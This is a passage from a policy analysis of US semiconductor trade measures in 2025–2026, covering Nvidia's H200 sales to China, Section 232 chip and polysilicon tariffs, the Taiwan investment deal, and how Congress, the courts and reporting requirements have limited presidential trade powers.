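Congress began to look closely only after Huang, who has since returned as chief executive, resigned in November 2026 over the Megaspeed scandal. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees, which oversee taxes and tariffs, opened an investigation that month. Two Republican-chaired House committees were already questioning Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and investigators interviewed Huang and Teter in early December.

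Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had told investigators that the administration asked Nvidia to donate to the new White House ballroom. Nvidia donated shortly before the government allowed H200 sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The timing is suspicious but does not show that the donation led to the approval. Meeks also asked why officials had not carefully vetted and rejected the H200 applications.

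Meeks went further after Teter's interview, telling the news channel MS NOW, "They were trying to do something illegal", according to Palmer's *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (2026). That may be a fair description of the 15% demand, but Nvidia never paid it, so Teter's testimony does not show that the government collected money unlawfully. The testimony also does not settle whether the later tariff is legal.

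The Republican majority drew attention to the security conditions. By Teter's account, Kessler sent him draft conditions for transferring H200s to China in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) also reports that the Chinese buyers wanted to use two intermediaries that press reports had linked to smuggling. Asked about this, Teter questioned whether diversion of chips inside China mattered.

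These conditions are meant to restrict the same companies that edited them. Regulators do often ask companies whether a rule is workable, and BIS needed to know how Chinese data centers could screen their users. But the criticism is more credible because it comes from the president's own party, and it concerns the part of the arrangement that officials defend on security grounds. If the conditions are weak, so is the argument that BIS replaced a ban with careful supervision.

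### What the charge has earned

By May 2026 American officials had approved the sale of about 879,000 chips to China. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the 25% duty on them would be about $6.6 billion. But very few had shipped. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that licenses were reaching a broader group of buyers while deliveries remained negligible.

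The Chinese government was part of the reason. In January, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). In August, Beijing began to let in limited numbers under its own case-by-case import licenses, with the first deliveries going to ByteDance and Tencent. By then, Chinese-made chips dominated the market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

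The US reportedly licensed each Chinese company to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to reconcile with the January rule, under which BIS still presumes it will deny a license when a Chinese company wants chips for a site in another country. Hong Kong might resolve the conflict, because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

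Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter it reported in November. The duty on those sales would have been at most about $600 million, and less if customs valued the chips below their sale price. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved by May.

The prospect of revenue helps explain why Trump designed the charge this way, but the Chips Arrangement has so far raised too little to matter to the federal budget. The IEEPA tariffs, by comparison, raised $166 billion in about a year. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and left Chinese data centers out of its next sales forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

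## Are the wider semiconductor tariffs about security?

The 25% duty that customs collects on chips bound for China is the first step in the plan Trump adopted in January 2026. The finding behind the plan covers almost every imported chip, the machines that make chips and the products that contain them. By early December 2026 Trump had repeatedly threatened a tariff that wide but had not imposed one, although in August he taxed products made from polysilicon, the raw material of chips. The security case for a wide tariff is stronger than the case for the narrow duty, because the United States does depend on foreign factories. How well a wide tariff would serve security depends mostly on who gets relief from it and what they do in return.

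### A wide investigation

When the Commerce Department opened its investigation in April 2025, it asked about bare wafers, older "legacy" chips, leading-edge chips, other microelectronics, and chipmaking machines and their parts. *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, notes that the department never defined the scope precisely. An observer can easily check whether a duty matches a finding about optical glass, but a finding about semiconductors and everything made from them rules out very little, because it would cover a duty on missile parts or on toasters.

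Trump was already using the prospect of a tariff as pressure. In April 2025 he said he had threatened the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC with a 100% tariff and that the company had increased its American investment as a result, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *The Biden administration gave TSMC billions to build its semiconductors*. In August 2025 he announced plans for a 100% tariff on chips in general that would exempt those made in the United States.

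Read literally, that exemption does nothing, because a chip made in Arizona is not an import. It would matter only if it also let a company with an American plant import its foreign-made chips duty-free. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks 2nd AZ Fab in U.S. Push* (2025) seems to read it that way, since it expected TSMC to qualify, but Trump never issued the tariff.

### What the second phase would do

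Trump's January proclamation set out two phases recommended by the commerce secretary. In the first, officials would negotiate with supplier countries and tax a very narrow group of chips. After the talks, the president would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with an offset program to lower the rates for companies that invested in American chip production or certain parts of the supply chain. Trump ordered the negotiations and said he "may consider" the second phase. The White House said in January that broader tariffs might come "in the near future".

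This sequence makes the unissued tariff a bargaining tool, since foreign governments negotiate knowing the tariff may follow. Such bargaining can still fit the finding. Section 232 expressly allows agreements, and a deal that brings chip plants to the United States addresses the shortage, as a waiver for foreign companies that build glassworks does. A deal that trades a lower chip tariff for farm purchases would not address the shortage.

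### The agreement with Taiwan

In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union secured a 15% ceiling on any Section 232 tariff on its chips. In January 2026, Taiwan and the United States announced the first deal that tied tariff relief to investment. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and the deal provides for another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain there. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore US Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* describes the second sum as credit guarantees. In exchange, Taiwan got a general tariff rate of 15%, as Roth reported in *The US claims it just strong-armed Taiwan into spending $250 billion*. It also got preferential treatment under any Section 232 chip tariff, in proportion to the capacity its companies build.

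Under a formula announced by the Commerce Department, a Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties during an approved construction period. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

Suppose a company builds a plant that can make 100,000 chips a month. It could import 250,000 chips a month duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterward. At full capacity, the plant's output would bring the company's duty-free supply to 250,000 chips a month, 40% of them American-made. The United States now fully makes about 10% of the chips it needs. Because companies have to build more to import more duty-free, the formula rewards them for reducing the dependence that the commerce secretary described.

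One weakness is that the larger allowance during construction gives a company a reason to finish slowly, so the scheme depends heavily on how strictly officials limit the approved period. Another is that the allowance is a discount on a tariff that does not yet exist, so its value depends on how credible Trump's threat to impose one is. The general 15% rate is a separate bargain that covers Taiwanese goods of all kinds and is not closely connected to chip supply.

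### The data-center exemption

A wide tariff would cost data centers the most. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that American companies imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid almost none of the new duty on them. A 25% duty on those imports would have come to about $36 billion.

Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for American data centers, but the duty's technical limits matter too. The law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the duty covers only chips within two narrow bands of processing score and memory bandwidth. The higher band ends at a score of 21,100, so the most powerful chips are not taxed, whatever their destination. If Trump removed only the exemption, the duty would apply to chips in the H200's class that data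 centers install. To tax the newest AI hardware, he would also have to widen the bands.

The commerce secretary had until July 1 to update Trump on the data-center market, to help him decide whether to change the tariff. The government had not published the update by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. The secretary may have delivered it privately, since Trump had not required it to be published. Companies planning data centers still don't know whether the exemption will last.

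The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in June that a 25% tariff on data centers would cost the economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The group represents companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimates are probably toward the high end. But companies could avoid the duty by building abroad, which would work against the government's effort to keep advanced chips where it can supervise them.

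### From August to December 2026

In late August Politico reported that the administration was considering tariffs on goods made with chips, such as laptops, game consoles and servers. Another idea was separate rates and quotas for each country, with guidance for its major chipmakers. Technology groups warned that higher hardware costs could slow data-center construction, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*.

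Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed part of the plan on September 2. He promised a "targeted" policy and summed it up as "if you build here, you don't pay" (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). South Korea's presidential office responded the next day that the details were not final (The Korea Times, *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks*, 2026).

Lutnick cited the drug tariffs as a model. He said drug companies earned relief by building in America and by accepting "most-favored-nation" terms, which tie American drug prices to the lower prices in other rich countries. Cheaper medicine may be worth bargaining for, but it does not reduce dependence on foreign factories. If officials copied that part of the model and asked chipmakers for concessions unrelated to supply, the tariff's goal would change.

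South Korea's two memory-chip companies, Samsung and SK hynix, have the most at stake after TSMC. In October the South Korean outlet Newsway (2026) reported that they might have to greatly expand their American investment if officials applied the Taiwanese formula to them. In its November findings on excess capacity, USTR noted that two Korean companies supply more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the main working memory in computers. But it left semiconductors out of its proposed duties because it treats them as a matter for Section 232, as An Yeong-guk (2026) explained in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. Section 232 tariffs currently cover hardly any memory chips, so the chips have so far mostly avoided both sets of duties.

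After attending a groundbreaking ceremony at TSMC's Arizona site on December 4, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026).

### Polysilicon: a tariff that took effect

China produces most of the world's polysilicon, which manufacturers turn into wafers for chips and solar panels. On August 6, after a separate Section 232 investigation, Trump imposed a 15% tariff on products made from polysilicon, along with price floors. His proclamation said the measures would help keep American production commercially viable, as BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026) reported.

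The price floors address the threat more directly than the tariff. American solar manufacturers have long accused Chinese companies of selling below cost with the help of subsidies. A subsidized seller can offset a 15% tariff by cutting its price by about 13%, but it gains nothing by cutting its price below an enforced floor.

The United States has only two polysilicon plants, one in Michigan and one in Tennessee. Protecting them fits the purpose of Section 232 well, because they already exist and could supply American chipmakers in a crisis. Under the chip tariff, however, buyers would have to wait years for many of the plants meant to replace imports.

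Much of the tariff's cost will fall on solar power, which weakens the security case. Solar companies buy far more polysilicon than chipmakers do, and their demand helps keep the plants open, so there is a reasonable argument for including solar products. But the administration also wants to compete with China in energy for its own sake, and the tariff serves both aims. A government concerned only with chips could have subsidized the two plants instead.

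### How strong is the security case?

The commerce secretary found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Taiwan is the main source of the most advanced chips it imports, according to Fox Business' *Trump says Taiwan is doubling the size of chipmaking plant in Arizona*. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade or war could cut off supplies that no other country could quickly replace.

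The country had a milder version of this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when chip factories shut down, especially overseas, and American car plants stopped their assembly lines for lack of parts. Fortune's *TSMC will spend $100 billion to expand chip manufacturing in U.S* (2025) describes how the shortages led to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, under which the Biden administration subsidized chip plants. Both parties have therefore accepted that dependence on foreign chips is a weakness. This sets chips apart from kitchen cabinets, and even from steel, where American mills could easily meet the military's needs.

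But the 10% figure is a poor guide to the military risk. It covers chips for every use, from fighter jets to dishwashers. The word "fully" probably also excludes chips that American factories make but send abroad for packaging. The secretary found that capacity was too low to meet both projected defense needs and growing commercial demand, but the proclamation does not separate the two. The department has not published its report, so outsiders can't see how many chips the armed forces need or which ones they can't get from American factories.

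A wide tariff could also hurt the buyers it is supposed to protect. The January duty exempts chips for government use, but a tariff on all chips and the products that contain them would raise the cost of military equipment unless officials kept that exemption and extended it to contractors. Prices would rise years before the new factories opened. In August 2025, TrendForce cited reports that TSMC's second Arizona plant would start production in late 2027. SK hynix's plant in Indiana, which will package high-speed memory for AI chips, should reach mass production in the second half of 2029.

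Dependence on Taiwan is also a narrower problem than dependence on imports. Chips from German or Japanese factories would still arrive if China blockaded Taiwan. Taxing those chips at the same rate as Taiwanese ones would push manufacturers toward the United States, but it would not reward them for building in other countries outside Taiwan, which would also reduce the most serious risk.

### Did the threats bring factories?

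The administration's best evidence is TSMC's growing commitment to Arizona.

| Date | TSMC's total pledge | US policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | Before the CHIPS Act and the chip tariff threats |
| By early 2025 | $65 billion | About $6 billion in subsidies |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Threats of high chip tariffs |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Trade and investment deal with Taiwan |
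| December 2026 | Up to $365 billion | New tariff threats |

The last total comes from Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026). Lutnick said of the March 2025 pledge that TSMC "never would have done it" without tariffs, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the July pledge to the deal with Taiwan.

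TSMC gives a different reason. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, thanked the administration in July but said the investment was meant to meet "strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". Fortune (2025) reported that the company and Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, had given the same reason for the March 2025 pledge.

Each side has a reason to prefer its own version, since Lutnick wants tariffs to look effective and TSMC does not want to seem to have given in to pressure. Demand for AI chips grew rapidly over the same period, so the sequence of pledges does not show whether demand or the threats caused them. Most likely, demand made the plants profitable and the threats affected where and how soon TSMC agreed to build them. Even so, the threats may have achieved more than a tariff would have, because they cost American buyers almost nothing.

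Companies can also pledge factories that they never build. Solidigm, an SK hynix subsidiary, has scrapped plans to spend about $45 billion on two plants in upstate New York that would have made NAND flash, the memory used for storage. SK hynix had hoped to pay for part of the project with revenue from an expanded plant in Dalian, China, but could not get American licenses to ship more chipmaking equipment there, according to Lee Min-hyung.

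The licensing delay fits the aim of limiting China's chip industry, but there was also a security reason to build the New York plants. Washington may have been right to put the first aim ahead of the second. But SK hynix now faces the threat of a tariff for not building enough in the United States, after export controls contributed to the loss of its largest American project.

### A tariff that fits the finding

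A tariff designed around the finding would first cover the chips that weapons and critical infrastructure need and that come mainly from Taiwan. Officials would announce a low rate that rose as American plants opened, so that buyers would not pay a high tariff on chips not yet made in the United States. Companies would earn relief by building and running plants, and lose it if they canceled their projects. The tariff would end when domestic capacity reached a stated level. The table compares this design with what officials have done or proposed.

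| Feature | What officials did or proposed | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate of defense and infrastructure needs | Summary in the proclamation; full report unpublished | Poor |
| Focus on critical chips from vulnerable sources | January duty on chips bound for China; August ideas include laptops and game consoles | Poor |
| Rate that rises as plants open | Threats of 100% and 300%, with no public schedule | Poor |
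| Relief for working factories | Taiwanese allowance tied to capacity | Good |
| Relief for companies that build | Lutnick's outline, with no published test of what counts as building | Unclear |
| Stated end point | None for the second phase; the secretary must say if the January duty is no longer needed | Weak |

The Taiwanese allowance shows that officials can write terms that closely follow the finding. If Trump imposes the second phase with similar terms for other countries, the change will mostly be scope growth, because the tariff would cover many more goods but still serve the aim of making chips at home.

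Officials would change the tariff's goal if they gave relief for things that do not produce chips, such as lower drug prices or general trade concessions, or if they kept the tariff for its revenue. Trump's threat in December leaves it unclear whether the goal would change. A rate that varies by industry and depends on whether a company has an American plant could help rebuild chip production, but it could equally apply to furniture makers.

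## Which limits have held, and which have not?

If Trump imposes the wider chip tariff, opponents will have to rely on the same limits used against earlier measures. The limits that held mostly took effect without the president's cooperation, such as an expiry date Congress wrote into a law or a court's reading of what a statute allows. Those that failed usually required Congress to override a president or officials to publish the evidence for their own decisions. Trading partners and large American buyers have sometimes achieved more, but they were protecting their own interests rather than the purpose of a law.

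### How Congress lost its majority veto

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by *concurrent resolution*, which needs a simple majority in both chambers and does not go to the president. A president therefore needed the support of about half of at least one chamber to keep an emergency in force.

The Supreme Court undid this arrangement in a deportation case. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and the immigration service decided to let him stay. The House canceled that decision under a statute that allowed either chamber of Congress to do so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that the House had in effect made law, which Congress can do only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution is not presented to the president, so the reasoning applied to emergencies too.

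In 1985 Congress changed the National Emergencies Act so that it needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the president can veto that resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, so if everyone votes, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

Trump's 2019 emergency over the Mexican border shows how much the change matters. He declared it to pay for a border wall after Congress refused most of the money. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Under the 1976 rule, those votes would have ended it that March. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

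Congress has ended one emergency by resolution, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. It succeeded because President Biden signed the resolution, although his administration had opposed it and planned to end the emergency a month later. As of January 2024, no emergency had ended without the president's assent.

### The votes on the 2025 tariffs

The tariffs that Trump imposed under IEEPA led to the most serious attempts to end an economic emergency. The table lists the main votes that opponents won.

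| Date | Emergency | Chamber | Vote to end it | Needed to override a veto | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Drugs from Canada | Senate | 51–48 | 66 | 15 |
| October 2025 | Brazil | Senate | 52–48 | 67 | 15 |
| October 2025 | Drugs from Canada | Senate | 50–46 | 64 | 14 |
| February 2026 | Drugs from Canada | House | 219–211 | 287 | 68 |

Trump declared the Brazilian emergency after accusing Brazil's government of "politically persecuting" its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, according to News From The States. He imposed a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, including coffee. Five Republican senators voted against him on Brazil. Four did so the next day on Canada, according to *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, from Senator Kaine's office.

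The Senate's votes to end the tariff emergencies could not take effect without the House, whose leaders would not allow a vote. Congress had given termination resolutions a fast track in the 1970s so that a committee or a filibuster could not stop them. But each chamber controls its own procedure, and House Republicans adopted a rule that barred votes on the tariff emergencies. When the rule expired in February 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend it until August, but three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the extension.

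The House voted the next day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* counts six Republicans in favor and one Democrat against, and calls the result an example of why Congress struggles to constrain presidents. Within an hour, Trump threatened retribution against the Republicans who had voted against him. One Republican who disliked the tariffs told a reporter that, with a veto certain, the vote was more of "a political thing". Even members who had voted for a bill could not be counted on to override a veto. The previous month, many House Republicans had switched sides to sustain Trump's vetoes of two bills that had passed with more than two-thirds of the vote. According to Fortune (2026), White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that "the president will make sure they don't repeal his tariffs".

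Representative Gregory Meeks, who had sponsored the Canada resolution, introduced *Terminating the national emergency declared to impose global tariffs* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on February 17. Three days later the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs. Congress had contributed votes and publicity through its 2025 and 2026 resolutions, but it had still not ended an emergency over a president's objection.

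The veto also makes it easy for members to avoid taking a position on the tariffs. A February 2025 Congressional Research Service briefing explained that a Congress that approved of the tariffs would not have to act to keep them in place. Members who oppose them have to vote publicly for a measure that will probably fail, while those who are unsure can wait for a court to rule.

A resolution the president can ignore is a weak limit. In June 2026 both chambers passed a war powers resolution on Iran, the Senate by 50 to 48. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

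Congress's 1980 override, which ended Carter's gasoline fee, remains the exception. That year Congress also created a special procedure for disapproving Section 232 measures on petroleum.

### Courts check the tool more than the threat

Judges have been much more willing to decide what a law allows than whether a president has a good reason to use it. They rejected the IEEPA tariffs and Carter's gasoline fee because the wording of the statutes did not authorize them, but in the steel cases they declined to examine whether the commerce secretary's finding was sound.

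The Brennan Center for Justice urged the Supreme Court to go further in the IEEPA case. Its brief accepted that courts rarely review whether an emergency exists, but argued that even broad presidential discretion did not extend to treating longstanding trade imbalances as one. Older precedents supported some judicial review of emergency claims. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), the Court held that judges could ask whether the housing emergency behind rent control in Washington had ended. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), it reviewed a Texas governor's claim that conditions in the oil fields justified using troops to limit production.

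The Court did not accept the invitation. Its caution has a practical basis, because judges can check a tariff against a statute without seeing intelligence reports but would need such evidence to assess a supply threat. As a result, a president who claims a power Congress did not grant is likely to lose in court, while one who uses a granted power for an unrelated purpose has a good chance of winning.

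Part of the problem is that under Section 232 the commerce secretary only recommends action, and the president decides. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but it covers only final decisions, and the president is not an agency. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) and *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review reports that officials had sent to the president, who then made the final decision. By the same reasoning, courts cannot use the Act to review a commerce secretary's report on chips or the president's decision that follows it.

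The commerce secretary recommended a 30% duty on semi-finished copper products, but Trump imposed 50%. A higher rate may have been justified, but neither official had to defend the difference under the ordinary test for arbitrary decisions.

*Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision, could weaken the president's advantage in disputes over what a statute means. The Court told judges to find the best reading themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable one. If they read Section 232 this way, they might examine more closely whether a duty on chips passing through a laboratory "adjusts" imports. The decision would do less to limit the finding that imports threaten national security, because Congress expressly gave that judgment to the secretary and the president. The government can also argue that older rules of deference to presidents on trade survive *Loper Bright*, which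 concerned agencies.

#### The exemption for export controls

A company has fewer ways to challenge a chip export rule than an importer has to challenge a tariff, because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. The case for the exemption is that a license decision may depend on intelligence about a buyer, and that if a court paused a control, goods would leave the country and nobody could recover them.

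In 2020 the Commerce Department put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over the use of forced labor. The company argued that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) did not allow officials to list a business for human rights abuses. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that it could ask only whether the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit, and found that the company was unlikely to show this.

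The outcome was reasonable, since protecting human rights is among ECRA's purposes. But the same narrow test would apply if BIS tightened or loosened a chip rule to gain something in trade talks. Congress told officials to use ECRA only to further its stated objectives but left almost nobody able to enforce that instruction in court. The exemption does not bar constitutional claims, which is one reason the ban on export taxes matters so much to critics of the 25% charge.

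### Deadlines, bans and missing reports

Congress also wrote specific limits into these laws, and the results depend on what happens when nobody acts.

| Limit | Result so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122 tariffs end after 150 days | Held | Only Congress can extend them |
| Emergencies end after one year | Mostly failed | The president can renew them alone |
| IEEPA exempts informational materials | Held against the TikTok ban | The company and its users sued |
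| ECRA bars license fees | Held against the 15% demand, in doubt for the 25% duty | Customs collects the later charge |
| Section 232 investigations end within 270 days | Often missed | Congress set no penalty |
| Officials publish Section 232 reports | Mostly failed | Congress set no deadline |

The laws in the first two rows both set time limits, but a Section 122 tariff needs a vote in Congress to continue, whereas an emergency needs only a notice from the White House. Trump's surcharge ended on schedule in July 2026 even though he still wanted tariffs, while the Iran emergency of 1979 is still in force.

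A ban on a specific act works when the act is easy to recognize and someone affected wants to stop it. The ECRA fee ban helped Nvidia resist the 15% demand, but the company has little reason to challenge a customs duty that comes with permission to sell. Congress can also weaken its own bans, as it did after the September 11 attacks by restoring a limited power to take ownership of foreign property.

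The requirement for an investigation has slowed officials, even without strict deadlines. In February 2026, Stratfor's *U.S.: Trump Administration Considers New National Security Tariff Investigations* relayed a report that the administration was preparing several new Section 232 cases to replace the IEEPA tariffs. By late August the administration had opened one, on anthracite coal. It had put most of its effort into Section 301, which has its own procedures but lets officials act against many countries at once.

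#### Reports that nobody can read

Section 232 sets no deadline for publishing the commerce secretary's reports, so officials have been able to impose tariffs before publishing the reports. The Commerce Department's own regulations provide for an executive summary in the Federal Register and full copies for public inspection, apart from classified or proprietary material.

The government was slow to release reports well before the chip case. The Cause of Action Institute, a legal advocacy group, requested the uranium report in April 2019 and sued that September. The government agreed to release it in July 2021 (Cause of Action Institute, 2021). The Trump administration also ignored the January 2020 deadline that Congress had set for releasing the car report (Steel Market Update, 2020). In 2021 two Republican senators asked Biden's commerce secretary for five unpublished reports, according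 to the Senate Banking Committee's *Toomey and Crapo Call on Commerce Dept. to Release Series of Reports*. Biden's officials published the car and uranium reports that year, after Trump, who had received them, left office.

The current administration has gone back to withholding Section 232 reports. An October 2025 letter released by Senator Cortez Masto's office (2025) complained that the Commerce Department had published no report for copper, wood, pharmaceuticals or heavy trucks, despite announcing tariffs on all four. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programs for Congress, asked for the copper report, the department refused. It claimed executive privilege and argued that Section 232 sets the only route for disclosure to Congress.

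GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) states that the Commerce Department had not published the report "as required by law". The department told GAO that it would publish the report once presidential action had concluded. That could take a long time, because Section 232 tariffs have no expiry date and Trump had ordered an update on copper markets so that he could consider more tariffs.

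GAO wrote its decision because Senators Tim Kaine and Ron Wyden wanted to use the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning agency rules. GAO concluded that the act did not apply because the report is not a rule. It only informs the president, who is free to reject it. Even if GAO had found that the act applied, the president could have vetoed a resolution overturning the report.

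The semiconductor report apparently remained unpublished in late August 2026. At that time, BIS's list gave only a start date for the chip case and the other 12 investigations opened since January 2025, whereas it dated most older cases by their reports. Officials can fairly argue that a public account of chip shortages might help an adversary, but Congress already lets them remove classified passages.

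### Pressure from governments and buyers

China has restrained US export controls more effectively than Congress has, by using its dominance in rare earths to get the affiliates rule suspended. That pressure made the rule something to trade but did not bring it closer to its original aim.

Allies have less leverage and have usually won discounts, such as lower rates on cars, instead of an end to tariffs. The WTO rulings against the metal tariffs changed nothing. Canada fared worse. After the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs on Canadian goods, Trump turned to Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows import bans and duties of up to 50% on countries that discriminate against American commerce. Newsroom America reported that he barred imports of Canadian beer, wine and large motorcycles starting September 29, 2026, and that combined duties on some Canadian aluminum reached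 100%. The House had voted to end the Canadian emergency seven months earlier.

American buyers have had more success, at least large ones such as the data-center companies that Trump exempted from the January chip duty. An Yeong-guk reported that the US Trade Representative also left information technology equipment, energy, critical minerals and some medicines out of the tariffs it proposed in November over excess capacity.

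Companies can also push against limits. Metal producers gain when officials extend a tariff to finished goods, and Nvidia gains from licenses to sell to China. Commercial pressure therefore limits a power only where the firms that lose from it have more influence than the firms that benefit. This pressure also tends to produce exemptions, which can make a tariff less costly to the economy but move it further from its stated purpose.

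### What reforms would have changed

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to strengthen these limits. The proposals differ greatly in how they would have affected the measures actually taken.

**Barring tariffs under IEEPA.** After Trump threatened Mexico with tariffs in 2019, members of Congress introduced four bills to stop presidents from using IEEPA for tariffs, but none passed. Any one of them would have prevented the 2025 tariffs, which collected $166 billion and led to refunds. The Supreme Court has since ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, so enacting a bar now would mainly guard against the Court reversing that ruling. The episode shows the advantage of clarifying an ambiguous power before a president has used it and has a program to defend.

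Several bills since 2019 would end a new emergency after about 30 days unless Congress approved it. Opponents would then need to block approval in only one chamber, instead of winning two-thirds of both to override a veto.

If emergencies expired unless Congress voted to approve them, the border emergency of 2019 would almost certainly have lapsed, since majorities in both chambers voted against it. So would the Canadian emergency of February 2025, because the Senate voted to end it two months later. Johnson's rule against votes in the House would have worked against the president by letting the emergency expire. The outcome for the worldwide tariff emergency is less certain, because some Republicans who disliked the tariffs might have voted to give Trump time to negotiate.

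This reform would not affect the chip duty or the chip export rules, because neither depends on an emergency. It could also let other export controls lapse. When Congress was too slow to renew the old export act, emergencies kept its rules in force. If Congress had also been too slow to approve those emergencies, controls on weapons-related technology would have lapsed. Several reform bills have exempted IEEPA, partly because so many sanctions depend on it, but an exemption that broad would also have covered the 2025 tariffs. A narrower one, for asset freezes and for export rules that Congress has already approved, would avoid most of the problem.

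The Congressional Research Service lists several pending bills that would limit presidents' tariff powers. One is S. 1272, which Senators Maria Cantwell and Charles Grassley introduced in April 2025. It would end new tariffs after 60 days unless Congress approved them. Under that rule, two Section 232 tariffs, Trump's 2018 increase for Turkey and the tariff on kitchen cabinets, would have needed a vote in Congress to continue. Members could then have considered whether the reason for the Turkish increase was steel mills or a jailed pastor, and whether kitchen cabinets are a security matter.

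The January 2026 chip duty would have expired in mid-March. Members of Congress might well have approved it, since some supported the arrangement with Nvidia and some have proposed writing existing Section 232 tariffs into law. But they would have had to decide openly whether the government should take a share of chip sales to China. Approval would also have answered the complaint that the charge breaks ECRA's ban on fees, though Congress still could not authorize a tax on exports.

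A milder 2019 proposal would have extended the petroleum disapproval procedure to all imports. It would probably have changed nothing, because the president could veto the disapproval.

In May 2026, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bipartisan *Section 232 Public Transparency Act*. It would require the Commerce Department to publish the unclassified parts of a report within 270 days of opening an investigation, or when the report goes to the president, if sooner, according to PRIA's *Section 232 Public Transparency Act*. Under that rule, the chip report would have become public by December 22, 2025, more than three weeks before the tariff. Companies and members of Congress could then have asked why a finding about American shortages led to a duty on chips bound for China.

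Wyden had already proposed an amendment in March that would require the secretary to publish past reports within one day of enactment, according to Congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026). Either measure would help, but the car report shows that officials can miss a firm deadline without consequence. Congress could borrow a better approach from the Congressional Review Act, which prevents a rule from taking effect until the agency has submitted it. If a Section 232 tariff could not start until the report was public, the administration would have a strong reason to publish.

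**Approval of chip licenses.** H.R. 6875 would generally prohibit licenses to export certain chips to China and other countries of concern unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving each one. It would have blocked the H200 sales, and the duty revenue from them, unless both chambers approved. The bill targets the loosening of controls during trade talks, where the evidence that the goal of export policy has changed is strongest.

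The bill would work more as a ban than as a check. BIS expected its 2022 rule alone to add about 1,600 license applications a year, and Congress could not pass nearly that many laws. A hospital would face much the same obstacle as a military laboratory. The bill would also leave officials free to suspend the affiliates rule, which covers many goods besides advanced chips. Requiring Congress to approve changes in license policy, such as the move from presumed denial to case-by-case review, would cover the important decisions and leave individual applications to BIS.

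### What would happen to speed?

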